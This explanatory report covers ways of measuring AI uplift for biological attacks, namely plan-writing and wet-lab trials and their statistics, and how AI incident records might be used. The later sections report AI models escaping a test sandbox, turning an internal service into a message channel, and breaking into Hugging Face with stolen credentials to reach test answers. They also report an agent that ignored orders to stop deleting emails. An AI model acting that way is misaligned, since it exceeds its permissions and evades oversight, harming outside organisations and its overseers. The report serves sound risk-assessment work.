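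Scores for written plans could overstate or understate the danger. A fluent plan may look more dangerous than it is because it leaves out practical skills that its author lacks. Anthropic's experts found that Mythos 5.1 gave overly optimistic plans and sometimes guessed at quantities, and that people who knew how to challenge it caught more of the errors. But an attacker may have much longer with the model than a volunteer's day or two. To find out which effect is larger, researchers have to give people a safe version of the practical work, as a few have done in laboratories.

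### When failed plans can rule out risk

There is still a good case for using these trials. Developers can finish one in time to affect a release, as Amazon did, and can repeat it after changing the model. A written plan is also better evidence that an attack would fail than that it would succeed. If skilled people with an unrestricted model produce plans with fatal gaps, a less skilled person with the same model and time would probably fail too. A regulator could accept that argument without trusting the experts' exact percentages.

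The argument holds only if the plans fail by a wide margin and the trial has enough participants. If none of 30 people with access to a model writes a workable plan, the 95% upper confidence limit on the success rate is still about 10%, by the rule of three. Even if the average plan is hopeless, the best one in a thousand may not be, and a small trial would probably not include it.

A non-significant difference also doesn't show that a model is harmless. Suppose 2 of 10 people succeed without a model and 4 of 10 with it. The difference is 20 points, but the approximate 95% interval runs from −19 to +59, so the data are consistent with a model that hinders people and with one that helps them enormously. Researchers can rule out a dangerous effect only if the top of the interval falls below the threshold. *Principles and Guidelines* recommends reporting intervals, but it also proposes a stricter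 significance level of 0.005 for new claims of an effect. That would reduce false alarms but miss more real effects, which is a bad tradeoff when a missed effect could contribute to mass deaths.

Developers are also seeing fewer plans that clearly fail. Anthropic cannot confidently rule out CB-1 abilities in its most capable models, so it has treated them as having those abilities and relies on safeguards to keep the risk low. It still argues that the models fall short of CB-2. In June 2026, it called that judgement "much less clear" for Claude Mythos 5 than for earlier models, and thought the model could significantly help well-resourced attackers if it had no safeguards. In September, Anthropic reported that Claude Opus 5.5 still had several of the weaknesses that had kept Mythos 5.1 below the threshold.

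*Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1* objects that such a judgement may depend on fewer than ten experts, with no outside organisation checking it. Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably falls below CB-2, but asks what score would have put it above that threshold and doubts that the method would give advance warning of a sudden jump in ability.

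## Uplift trials that measure laboratory work

Someone who writes a good laboratory plan may still contaminate every sample when carrying it out. A few research groups have therefore had people work in a real laboratory with harmless materials and measured what they produced, so that success doesn't depend on an expert's opinion of the plan. These studies take months to organise, and only one published trial has had more than about ten participants.

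### The Active Site trial

Active Site, a research nonprofit in Cambridge, Massachusetts, ran that trial between June and August 2025. It enrolled 153 participants with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant techniques (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). Most were undergraduates, and half came from biological fields. An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 of them to use the internet and language models, and 76 to use the internet alone. Both groups could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

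The tasks stood in for the work of building a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells over several generations, assembling pieces of DNA, and producing a harmless virus that cannot replicate by itself. The trial also included a warm-up with pipettes and a final task measuring RNA. The investigators supplied a fully equipped laboratory but told participants only what they had to produce. Participants had to work out a method themselves and pick the right materials from a list that included irrelevant ones. They could try each task as often as they liked.

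People in the model group could switch among the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally screen for dangerous requests. The investigators blocked AI tools for everyone else, including the AI summaries in search engines. Four of the 76 people in the internet group later said they had occasionally used AI to study. The scientists who tested the samples did not know which group had produced them. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body for AI developers, provided part of the funding and had a representative on the advisory board but no authority over the design.

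The investigators had registered success at all three core tasks as their main outcome. Four people with models (5.2%) and five people without them (6.6%) achieved it. The risk ratio was 0.79 (95% interval 0.24 to 2.62), so the result is compatible with models cutting the success rate by three quarters or more than doubling it. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the rates for each task.

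| Task | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Using pipettes (warm-up) | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA | 16% | 18% |
| Producing a harmless virus | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| **All three core tasks** | **5.2%** | **6.6%** |

The clearest sign of uplift was in growing cells. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance among all participants (P = 0.059). Among the 128 who attended at least 35 sessions, 80% of those with models succeeded, compared with 63% of those without (P = 0.025). People with models also finished this task about six days sooner on average. The comparison among regular attenders is weaker evidence than it looks, because dropping people after random assignment can make the groups less alike, and because the investigators compared several tasks, which makes a chance finding more likely.

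The table also shows how multiplying success rates can mislead. Participants had to grow cells before they could try to produce the virus, so completing the core tasks meant succeeding at both virus production and DNA assembly. If success at one had been unrelated to success at the other, about 2.9% of the model group and 2.2% of the internet group would have managed both. The actual rates were about twice as high for the model group and three times as high for the internet group, because the same people tended to succeed at both. Multiplying would therefore have put the model group ahead, although the internet group had the higher actual rate.

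### How large an effect the trial could detect

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. About 75 people per group would have given them a 90% chance of detecting that difference. With five successes in the internet group, the model group would have needed 13, or 17%, for the difference to be significant.

Suppose models really doubled the success rate, from p₀ = 6.6% to p₁ = 13.2%. For an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% level, the number of people needed in each group is approximately

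n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)².

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the 80% chance of detection. With these rates,

n ≈ 7.84 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.00436 ≈ 317.

A slightly more exact formula gives 320 people per group, so the trial would have needed about 640 people, more than four times as many as took part. Hong and colleagues used a one-sided test, which tests only for a benefit from models and would require about 250 people per group. They calculated that the trial had a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

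The top of the interval is 2.62, so the main result is quite useful to a regulator who worries only about a fivefold increase in beginners' success, but of little use to one who worries about any doubling.

### Progress short of completion

Because so few people finished, Hong and colleagues went back after seeing the results and analysed all five tasks together. Their statistical model let information from each task inform the estimates for the others and allowed for differences in skill between participants. For the core tasks, it estimated that models multiplied the success rate by 1.32, with a 95% credible interval from 0.69 to 2.35, meaning that the model gives a 95% probability to that range. For a typical task of the same kind that the trial had not included, the estimate was 1.42, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. (The upper end matches that of the main result by coincidence.)

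The raw ratio of 0.79 became 1.32 because the analysis pulled the core result towards results from tasks in which the model group had done better. That adjustment is reasonable if models help about equally with different tasks, but the participants' conversations suggest they don't. The models gave usable step-by-step instructions for growing cells, but for assembling DNA they often gave wrong sequences and recommended the wrong materials.

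The investigators also divided the last four tasks into 22 steps. The model group had the higher completion rate on 21 of them, all but the final step of DNA assembly. These 21 results are not independent, because anyone who reached a late step had also passed the earlier ones. An analysis that accounted for the order of the steps put the probability that models helped people get further at between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. This partial progress would matter most for someone who could keep working after the eight weeks.

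### The forecasts

Before the trial's results were known, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 77 people to predict them. Some were superforecasters, people with a record of accurate forecasts, and the rest were experts in biosecurity or virology. *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* (Parry, Williams and colleagues) gives their median predictions for the share of each trial group that would complete the core tasks.

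| Forecasters | Internet only | With models |
|---|---|---|
| 17 virologists | 30% | 40% |
| 30 superforecasters | 8% | 16% |
| All 77, including 30 biosecurity experts | 12% | 27% |
| **Actual result** | **6.6%** | **5.2%** |

The virologists' forecasts were furthest from the result, mainly because they greatly overestimated how well beginners would do without AI. There were only 17 virologists, so the comparison is noisy, and statistical tests found no significant difference between them and the other forecasters. Still, the experts thought the work was easier than it was, and the forecasts offer a rare check on the kind of expert judgement that plan-writing trials rely on.

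Participants' opinions can't replace a control group either. Between weeks two and eight, people without models became more convinced that models would have helped them, while people with models became less convinced that the models had helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. These findings are a reason for caution about Anthropic's recent exercises, in which people who had used a model estimated how they would have done without it.

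### Wrong advice and missing skill

Zhang and colleagues found that beginners using models of the same generation beat experts on written virology questions. One possible explanation for the gap between written and laboratory results is that beginners lacked tacit knowledge, the know-how people pick up through practice and find hard to put into words. If so, better written advice would not have helped them much. But the models may also have given bad advice.

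Researchers at SecureBio and RAND looked for an answer in the participants' conversations and laboratory notebooks. Their reanalysis, *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), focuses on DNA assembly. Before doing anything by hand, participants had to choose the right pieces of DNA from a library and a suitable way to join them. A model given enough information could have worked out both.

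The original analysis counted 56 of the 60 people who requested materials as having asked for the right ones. Only 12 went on to succeed, which made laboratory skill look like the main obstacle. But many of the 56 had requested both right and wrong pieces of DNA, then used the wrong ones. Rodriguez and colleagues recounted using each person's notebook entry for the last attempt.

| Participants with models | Number |
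|---|---|
| Assigned to the group | 77 |
| Requested materials | 60 |
| Used the right pieces of DNA in their last attempt | 33 |
| Also used a workable method | 29 |
| Succeeded | 12 |

On the first count, about one in five people with the right materials succeeded in the laboratory. On the second, 12 of the 29 people with a workable approach succeeded (41%). Those without a workable approach might have failed even with one, and those who chose well may also have been better with their hands. Rodriguez and colleagues therefore treat 41% as an upper limit on the success rate at this step.

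The reanalysis makes it hard to treat the trial as proof that the need for practical skill stops beginners. People without models succeeded at the same task about as often as people with them, so the reanalysis does not show that bad advice hid a large benefit. The models' advice was apparently no better, on balance, than what people found online.

Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the important mistakes and handle badly written prompts better. They reasonably think a new trial could find more uplift, but a correct answer helps only if the person asks for it, recognises it and acts on it. In the medical trial described earlier, much of the models' accuracy was lost in these steps.

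Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, question how much of a barrier tacit knowledge is and object that the term lumps together skills that take very different amounts of time to learn. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision or weeks without it. Learning to follow a whole procedure reliably, or to spot common failures, takes weeks to months. Learning to diagnose a failure that nobody has documented takes years. They argue that the simplest routes to misuse need only the basic skills, which large numbers of students and amateurs have.

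The Active Site trial partly supports them. More than half of the people without models learned to keep human cells alive, which experts had expected to be difficult because scientists usually learn it from a mentor. Yet only 12% of that group produced the harmless virus. Students also normally have teachers, so their success is weaker evidence of what someone could manage alone. The main question is whether a catastrophic attack would require solving problems that nobody has written down. If it would, the skills that take longest to learn matter most, and a trial whose tasks all have documented solutions cannot measure how well a model replaces those skills.

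### Los Alamos and later studies

Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US government research centre, ran a smaller pilot with ten employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Half had only the internet, and the other half also had OpenAI's o1 model. Participants had three days to make bacteria produce a harmless precursor of insulin, and those who failed could then try again (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025, *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*).

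Three of the five people with the model finished on the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. After the second attempt, the totals were four and three. A chemical test confirmed the product for three people with the model and two without it. We can infer almost nothing about the size of the uplift from a difference of one person. Staff also gave hints to anyone who was stuck, so the people without the model had help that a lone attacker would lack.

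Romero-Severson and colleagues conclude, more radically, that uplift studies should give up on statistical significance. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude and motivation, and that researchers would learn more by recording where participants go wrong. For example, they noticed that an earlier version of ChatGPT with voice and video kept telling volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had no red button. Developers could use such observations to decide which kinds of help to restrict.

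Differences between people are the reason to recruit many of them and assign them at random. Investigators can also keep detailed notes during such a trial, and careful observation explained a good deal in the SecureBio and RAND reanalysis.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has connected written plans to laboratory results in another way. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, people without expertise who used models had 4.7 times the odds of writing workable instructions for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet (95% interval 2.8 to 7.9). AISI's scoring guide marks instructions as unworkable if they lack an essential component. To check the scores, AISI tested a selection of AI-written instructions in a laboratory. These tests give the scores more support than expert opinion alone would.

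Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* says success was "almost five times more likely", but that figure is an odds ratio, not a ratio of probabilities. The article also quotes AISI's finding that "novices can succeed at hard wet lab tasks" when they have a model. That shows what novices can do with a model, but measuring uplift also requires the success rate of people without one.

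Active Site has organised a new study of beginners in 2026, according to *Active Site*, a MATS page recruiting research fellows. The results have not yet appeared. Nobody seems to have published a laboratory trial of uplift among experienced biologists.

### Beginners and experts

One reason to test beginners is that they far outnumber experts. Suppose that one person in a million would kill a great many others if they could. A country of 300 million people would then contain 300 such people, of whom an average of 0.2 would be among its 200,000 holders of biology doctorates. The experts would pose the larger threat only if each were more than 1,500 times as likely to succeed as a beginner.

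That could easily be true of a project with many difficult steps, where a beginner has almost no chance of success. The people behind the best-known biological attacks often had scientific training. Members with graduate degrees led the biological weapons programme of Aum Shinrikyo, a Japanese cult, and the FBI concluded that a US government biodefence scientist had sent the anthrax letters of 2001. Experts can also recognise a model's mistakes and ask better questions, so models may become useful to them first. If so, a developer that waited for beginners to succeed would get its warning late.

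Models could still add more to the total risk through beginners, by making a very large number of people with bad intentions capable of harm. For early warning, though, experts are the more important gap, especially people with some training who lack one particular skill.

Experts are harder to study. One may have three years of experience and another twenty, so a small trial could easily end up with unequal groups. Researchers could instead have each expert do two similar tasks, one with a model and one without, in random order. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the Active Site paper, adds in a post for the AI-testing nonprofit METR (2026) that success is hard to define when a team is designing something new. Such research would also need closer oversight because participants might discover something dangerous.

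### What an attacker would do differently

The trial may have underestimated what a determined person could do with the same models. Participants had four hours of training in using them and could not study between sessions. About 40% of those with models never uploaded a photograph, although they could have shown a model pictures of their cells. An attacker might work for years and would probably get better at using the models.

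However, the people who used the models most did not do noticeably better at growing cells, the only task with enough successes to check. The estimate is imprecise. For a given increase in use, the odds of success could have fallen by as much as 29% or risen to as much as 2.7 times their level. People who were struggling may also have asked for more help, which would make heavy use look less effective than it was.

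Other features made success easier than it would be for an attacker. Participants did not have to find a laboratory, buy equipment or obtain materials. They did each task separately, and the investigators had simplified some tasks. The models had no safety classifiers. Active Site also considers the harmless virus generally simpler to build than influenza.

These advantages raised the success rate in both groups, so we can't tell from them whether the trial exaggerated the uplift. If models are especially good at helping people set up a laboratory, leaving that work out would have made them look less useful than they are. But if people can get past those early obstacles only with human contacts or money, the trial would have exaggerated the models' practical value. METR doesn't settle whether the trial overstated or understated the uplift overall.

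Developers released four new frontier models while the trial was running, and the leading models of December 2026 are well over a year newer than most of those the participants used. The uplift estimate therefore applies to models that few attackers would now choose. The success rate without models should go out of date more slowly, and experts had disagreed widely about it before the trial.

### Trials that calibrate faster tests

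In the METR post, Righetti proposes running large laboratory trials about every six months, separately from the release of any one model. Developers would still run quick tests before each release, and the trials would show how far to trust those tests. A developer that learned of a problem could then strengthen the safeguards on a model already in use. Righetti accepts that this works only if a few months of higher risk are tolerable and the release can be reversed. It would not work for a model that anyone can download.

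The Active Site trial cost $1.9 million, compared with an estimated $0.4 million and $2.9 million for two leading biology benchmarks. A trial able to detect a doubling would cost about $8 million if costs rose in proportion to the number of participants, but probably less because most of the costs are fixed. Righetti thinks skilled staff are scarcer than money. Four people had to work on the Active Site trial for more than a year.

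Romero-Severson and colleagues propose a similar approach. They would run one or more large studies to find out exactly where models help, then build an automated test around those points. Active Site hopes to turn its participants' records into a simulated laboratory, where a person or an AI agent would choose each step and get the result that comparable people got in reality. MATS describes plans to check such predictions against real outcomes that the researchers had held back. That check is essential because a simulation based on past participants may have no record of what happens when a better model suggests a step none of them tried.

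Calibration of this kind would be a limited version of how medical statisticians validate a surrogate. It would pair the gain in test scores with the gain in laboratory success, but at one comparison every six months, ten pairs would take five years. Even with 11 trials, the myeloma analysis left the strength of the relationship very uncertain. Researchers could test several models in each trial, but each model would need its own participants, and 77 people were too few to measure even one effect precisely.

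Righetti points out that waiting for a clear result before building safeguards would be a mistake. Developers need months to build and test the programs that screen dangerous requests. They could decide in advance which trial results would make those safeguards mandatory, and have them ready before the trial starts.

### From a laboratory result to a catastrophe

A future trial might find that 40% of beginners complete the core tasks with a model and 7% without one. The outcome would be objective, and random assignment would show that the model caused the difference. This would be much better evidence than a high score on a written plan. But the trial would have tested volunteers making harmless products in a well-stocked laboratory, so it would not directly measure catastrophic risk.

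Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, warns against this kind of inference. Finding errors planted in published instructions, for example, does not show that a model can help someone work out why an experiment failed. The two abilities may overlap, but the second needs its own test. Similarly, a person who succeeds at three separate tasks may not be able to combine them into one project, which the Active Site trial did not require anyone to do.

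An attacker would also have to want to cause mass harm and persist through months of failure. They would need to obtain materials without alerting anyone, make a dangerous agent instead of a harmless one, produce enough of it, and release it in a way that infected people. Doctors and governments would then try to limit the deaths. The trial would not show which of these steps, if any, a model would help with.

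Parry and colleagues asked forecasters to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028, whether from an accident or an attack, that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. Before the trial's results came out, the median estimate was 0.3%. Of the 65 forecasters who answered again after learning the results, 26 lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The forecasters also considered a hypothetical repeat of the trial in which 25% of people with newer models completed the core tasks, compared with 5% of people without them. Their median estimate rose to 0.7%, so a fivefold increase in laboratory success roughly doubled the risk they expected.

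## Incident records and near misses

Unlike uplift trials, which stop before anyone does harm, incident records cover events outside any trial, such as a fraud that used a cloned voice or an AI agent that kept trying to delete its user's emails despite orders to stop. People have collected thousands of these events, but they are useful here only if we can learn something about very large harms from small ones.

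### Who keeps the records

The Responsible AI Collaborative, a nonprofit, runs the AI Incident Database. Anyone can submit a report, and editors decide whether it describes an incident, which *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) defines as "an alleged harm or near harm event where an AI system is implicated".

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy countries, tracks AI incidents automatically. Its monitor draws on a news service that processes more than 150,000 articles a day, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. Software labels an event an incident if harm has occurred and a hazard if harm is only plausible.

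California and the European Union instead require developers to report.

| Record | Who reports | What triggers an entry | What the public sees | Latest count |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Anyone | An alleged harm or near harm | Every entry and its sources | Entry 1828, mid-November 2026 |
| OECD monitor | Nobody; software scans the news | News of a harm or a plausible future harm | Every entry, with an AI-written summary | About 19,565, early December 2026 |
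| California's SB 53 | Developers must; the public may | Mostly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm | A yearly anonymised summary, from 2027 | None published |
| EU AI Act | Developers of the most capable general-purpose models | A serious incident, such as a death or lasting disruption of critical infrastructure | No routine publication | None published |

### What the public counts measure

The AI Incident Database is growing faster. Going by the numbers in Atherton (2025), *AI Incident Roundup*, it added 101 entries between August and October 2025. It added 148 between May and July 2026, and about 210 in the next three and a half months.

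Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, warns against using the 148 new entries to measure how often harm occurs. At least 15 of them concern Kosovo, because Atherton noticed reports of fake election videos there and then searched the local press for earlier cases. Some of the others describe events from several years ago. The database's history page describes its contents as "public incidents", meaning those that reached the popular or research press.

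The OECD's total rose by about 2,500 in eleven weeks, from 17,048 in mid-September. Its list for 2 December included a cyberattack that exposed an internet provider's customer data, a copyright lawsuit, and a warning from Elon Musk that AI could cause human extinction. The monitor labelled the warning a hazard, so it added as much to the total as the cyberattack did.

Only the developers know how much people use each model, so others can't turn these counts into rates. If people use AI twice as much and the risk per use stays the same, the number of incidents will double. The OECD's *AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* instead divides incidents by the volume of AI news and reports that this share has fallen, while *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026), a conference presentation on the same data, found it stable. Either result could reflect how much journalists wrote about other AI topics,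 such as companies' share prices.

Attention also affects what people report. Within two weeks of OpenAI's July 2026 disclosure about the Hugging Face break-in, Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute made disclosures about their own cybersecurity tests, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. A monthly chart of incidents would show a jump that summer, which could mean that models had become more dangerous or that organisations had looked harder and become more willing to talk.

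*Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) points out that public sources rarely include an agent's reasoning or browsing history, without which it is hard to find out why the agent acted as it did. Researchers can still compare similar cases, as *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) does to learn why some harms prompt a response and others don't. That paper also warns that sampling bias heavily affects the database's statistics.

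### Reports required by law

California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services, or 24 hours to alert a suitable authority if someone is in imminent danger. The law recognises four kinds of incident:

- Someone steals, alters or gains unauthorised access to a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and a person dies or is injured as a result.
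- A catastrophic risk, as the law defines it, materialises and causes harm.
- A developer loses control of a model and a person dies or is injured.
- A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially higher catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to provoke it does not count.

Only the last of these can be a near miss. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the Hugging Face break-in injured nobody and that the state said it fell below the reporting threshold. Similar laws in Illinois and New York would not have required a report either, according to AEI's *An OpenAI model escaped its sandbox and broke into another company*.

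California's expert advisers suggested a public registry of AI incidents like those for aviation and medicines, according to Farella Braun + Martel's *California's new roadmap for frontier AI policy*. The state instead has a confidential portal, and the reports are exempt from its public records law. Starting on 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce an annual summary. Because the summaries will be anonymised and aggregated, researchers may be unable to match incidents to particular models. Without that information, they could not test whether high scores on capability tests predict more incidents.

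The EU's trigger is broader. Under the AI Act, a serious incident can be a death, serious damage to health, property or the environment, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of laws protecting fundamental rights. The code of practice also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, so it may include an event like the Hugging Face break-in. It sets reporting deadlines of between two and 15 days, depending on the harm. But the reports go to the Commission's AI Office, which does not appear to have published any figures.

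Neither system has yet produced data that outside researchers can use. In November 2026 the state's advisers recommended expanding incident reporting. *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) refers to "dozens of recent incidents" in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses on outside platforms. If that figure is right, the law's definition does not cover most of the events that worry the state.

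### Fixed ratios of minor to major accidents

If these gaps were filled and every small harm were recorded, the simplest way to estimate the number of large harms would be to assume a fixed ratio of small harms to large ones.

Herbert Heinrich, who worked for an American insurance company, estimated in *Industrial Accident Prevention* (1931) that out of every 330 similar workplace accidents, 300 caused no injury, 29 a minor injury and one a major injury. Generations of safety managers drew these numbers as a triangle, and many concluded that preventing the small accidents at the bottom would reduce the large ones at the top in proportion.

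The ratio has not held up well. The safety engineer Fred Manuele noted that nobody could check it because the original records had disappeared. Frank Bird analysed about 1.75 million accidents in 1969 and found ten minor injuries for each serious one, instead of Heinrich's 29. Manuele also cited US workers' compensation claims from 1999 to 2003. Claims under $2,000 became 34% less frequent, but claims over $50,000 became only 7% less frequent. If the ratio were fixed, both would have fallen by the same percentage. Antti Saloniemi and Hanna Oksanen found in 1998 that deaths in Finnish construction tended to be more common in years with fewer recorded accidents.

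Small and large accidents often have different causes, so a company can prevent many falls and cuts without checking whether a tank might overflow. In March 2005 an explosion at BP's refinery in Texas City killed 15 people. BP's injury rates had been improving, and an independent panel chaired by former US secretary of state James Baker found that the company had mistaken this for evidence that its refineries were well protected against explosions.

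AI incident records are even more mixed. The 148 entries from May to July 2026 include 27 about scams and impersonation, 25 about political influence and 19 about errors such as invented legal citations. Only 11 concern AI agents and cybersecurity. A tool that detects cloned voices could prevent hundreds of frauds without making a biological attack any less likely. We therefore can't estimate the risk of catastrophe by multiplying the total by a ratio, and a falling total could be falsely reassuring.

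### Precursor analysis in nuclear power

Nuclear engineers developed a better method, which starts with the details of a single event. A precursor completes part of the path to an accident without reaching it. Analysts take the failures that happened as given and estimate the probability that the remaining safeguards would also have failed:

p = P(core damage | the failures that occurred).

On 24 September 1977, the Davis-Besse reactor in Ohio lost part of its water supply while running at about 9% power. A relief valve opened to reduce the pressure and then stuck open, letting cooling water escape. A misleading instrument reading made the operators think the system had too much water, so they turned off the emergency supply. After about 20 minutes they realised that the valve was open and closed another valve behind it. The reactor core was undamaged.

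In early 1978, Bert Dunn, an engineer at the reactor's manufacturer, warned colleagues that operators at other plants might also turn off the emergency water too soon. The company had not passed his warning on to its customers by 28 March 1979, when the same kind of valve stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. That reactor was at nearly full power, and its operators also cut back the emergency water. They took more than two hours to close off the leak, and about half the core melted.

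In 1982 Joseph Minarick and Christine Kukielka published the first large precursor study for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission. They screened about 19,400 event reports from 1969 to 1979 and found 169 precursors. They estimated that a precursor at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant had about a 7% probability of leading to core damage, given what had already gone wrong.

Analysts can add these probabilities together to estimate an accident rate. If k precursors occur during T years of reactor operation, then

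accidents per reactor-year ≈ (p₁ + p₂ + … + pₖ) / T.

Analysts can partly overcome the rarity of nuclear accidents by learning from near misses. If 100 reactor-years produced ten events that each had a 1% chance of becoming an accident, the implied rate would be one accident per 1,000 reactor-years. Minarick and Kukielka estimated between 1.7 and 4.5 cases of severe core damage per 1,000 reactor-years. An official study in 1975 had estimated about one core melt per 20,000 reactor-years, a rate at least 30 times lower.

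But the method has not been proved accurate. Minarick and Kukielka calculated the 7% after Three Mile Island, so it was not a prediction. Dunn had recognised the danger without calculating anything. American commercial reactors have since run for more than 4,000 reactor-years without another core-damage accident. At the rates in the 1982 study, there should have been at least seven. Those rates may have been too high, as the industry argued at the time, but plants also changed their equipment and training after Three Mile Island.

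### The Hugging Face break-in as a precursor

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* describes how OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking ability. OpenAI had turned off the filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks and had placed them in an environment with no direct internet access. The models got out through a previously unknown flaw in an internal service that fetched software. They then inferred that Hugging Face might hold the answers to their test and broke in, partly with stolen credentials. Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing.

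According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), OpenAI's agents had turned the same internal service into an improvised message board before the breach. OpenAI later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and other third-party impact from misaligned models* calls the break-in the most severe event of its kind that the company has found. The immediate damage was limited, but Booth (2026) observes in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that it could have been much worse in a hospital or power grid. Precursor analysis would try to estimate how likely that worse outcome was.

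Only the first row of the table below comes from the incident record. The other probabilities are invented, with one column for an optimistic analyst and one for a pessimistic analyst. Each of these probabilities is conditional on the rows above it.

| Step | Basis | Optimist | Pessimist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models escape a test and break into another organisation | Happened | 100% | 100% |
| The organisation runs a hospital, power grid or similar service | Invented | 1% | 10% |
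| Its staff fail to stop the intrusion in time | Invented | 20% | 60% |
| The intrusion shuts down the service | Invented | 5% | 30% |
| Backups fail and more than 50 people die | Invented | 1% | 10% |
| **Catastrophe, given the escape and break-in** | Invented | **1 in 1,000,000** | **about 1 in 560** |

The two answers differ by a factor of 1,800, although neither analyst chose an absurd number for any step. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission counts an event as a precursor if the probability of core damage is at least one in a million, and as a significant precursor if it is at least one in a thousand. By those standards, the break-in would barely qualify as a precursor under the optimist's estimate but would be a significant one under the pessimist's.

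Nuclear analysts also have to use judgement, especially about human error, but they have records of how often valves and pumps fail. Some of the missing AI figures could be measured. Researchers could test models against the security staff of a simulated hospital and count how often the staff stopped them. It is harder to estimate how likely a model is to target a hospital, because that depends on what the model is trying to do. These models were looking for test answers, which a hospital would not have, but a model with another task might target one.

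The method is still useful without a reliable total. Analysts can compare events by how many safeguards remained, and on almost any assumptions the Hugging Face break-in came closer to catastrophe than the attempted deletion of someone's emails. Analysts can also see which repair would help most. But they need reports of failed safeguards, whether or not anyone was hurt. American nuclear plants had to file such reports, so Minarick and Kukielka had 19,400 to examine.

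Some catastrophes may have no visible precursors. A person planning a biological attack could ask a model for advice over many months without causing any harm that a journalist or regulator would notice, and well-hidden sabotage by a model would not appear in incident records either. Precursor analysis, like the link-by-link calculation, misses any path that nobody has thought of.

### How drug regulators find signals in incomplete reports

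Drug regulators also work with incomplete reports. Doctors and patients can tell the FDA about a suspected side effect, and companies must pass on the reports they receive. The reports don't show how many people took the drug. Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir reviewed 37 studies in 2006 and found that the typical reporting system missed about 94% of side effects. Publicity also leads to more reports, as it does with AI.

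Regulators partly get around the missing denominator by comparing reports with one another. Let a be the number of reports about a drug that mention a particular reaction and b the number that mention other reactions. Let c and d be the same two numbers for all other drugs. The proportional reporting ratio is

[a / (a + b)] / [c / (c + d)].

If the reaction makes up 10% of reports about one drug and 1% of reports about the others, the ratio is 10. Stephen Evans and colleagues described the method in 2001 with an example from the United Kingdom. Of 55 reports about the antibiotic rifabutin, 41 mentioned uveitis, an inflammation of the eye, compared with about 1 in 790 reports about other drugs. The difference was far too large to dismiss, even though nobody knew how many people had taken rifabutin.

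Reports have also exposed harms that earlier trials were too small to confirm. The United States licensed a vaccine against rotavirus, a cause of severe diarrhoea, in August 1998, after trials that included about 10,000 vaccinated infants. By July 1999, officials had received 15 reports of vaccinated infants with a rare and dangerous bowel obstruction, and recommended suspending the vaccine. Researchers then compared affected infants with healthy ones and confirmed the link. They estimated that the vaccine caused roughly one extra case per 10,000 vaccinated infants.

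An AI regulator could use the same ratio to check whether break-ins make up an unusually large share of the reports about one model. It would need to know which model each report concerns, but reporters sometimes leave that out. In late October 2026, AI agents in a safety firm's tests tried to exploit the website of Epoch AI, a research group. The AI Incident Database lists Epoch's account, which does not name the models because Epoch had not independently verified which ones were involved.

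The comparison also requires several cases of the harm, so it could reveal a new type of fraud or intrusion but could not estimate the probability of a first catastrophe. Drug regulators can follow up a signal with a proper study, as they did with the rotavirus vaccine. A similar study of AI would need usage records, which mostly belong to the developers.

### When a record can refute a claim of safety

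Incident records can disprove a claim of safety even when they are too incomplete to support one. Suppose ten developers each claim that their models have less than a 1% chance per year of breaking into an outside organisation during testing. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed such break-ins in 2026. If the claims were true and the events independent, the chance that three or more of the ten developers would have such a break-in in one year would be at most about 1 in 8,800. Rejecting the claims doesn't require knowing how many tests the companies ran, because the claims are about risk per year.

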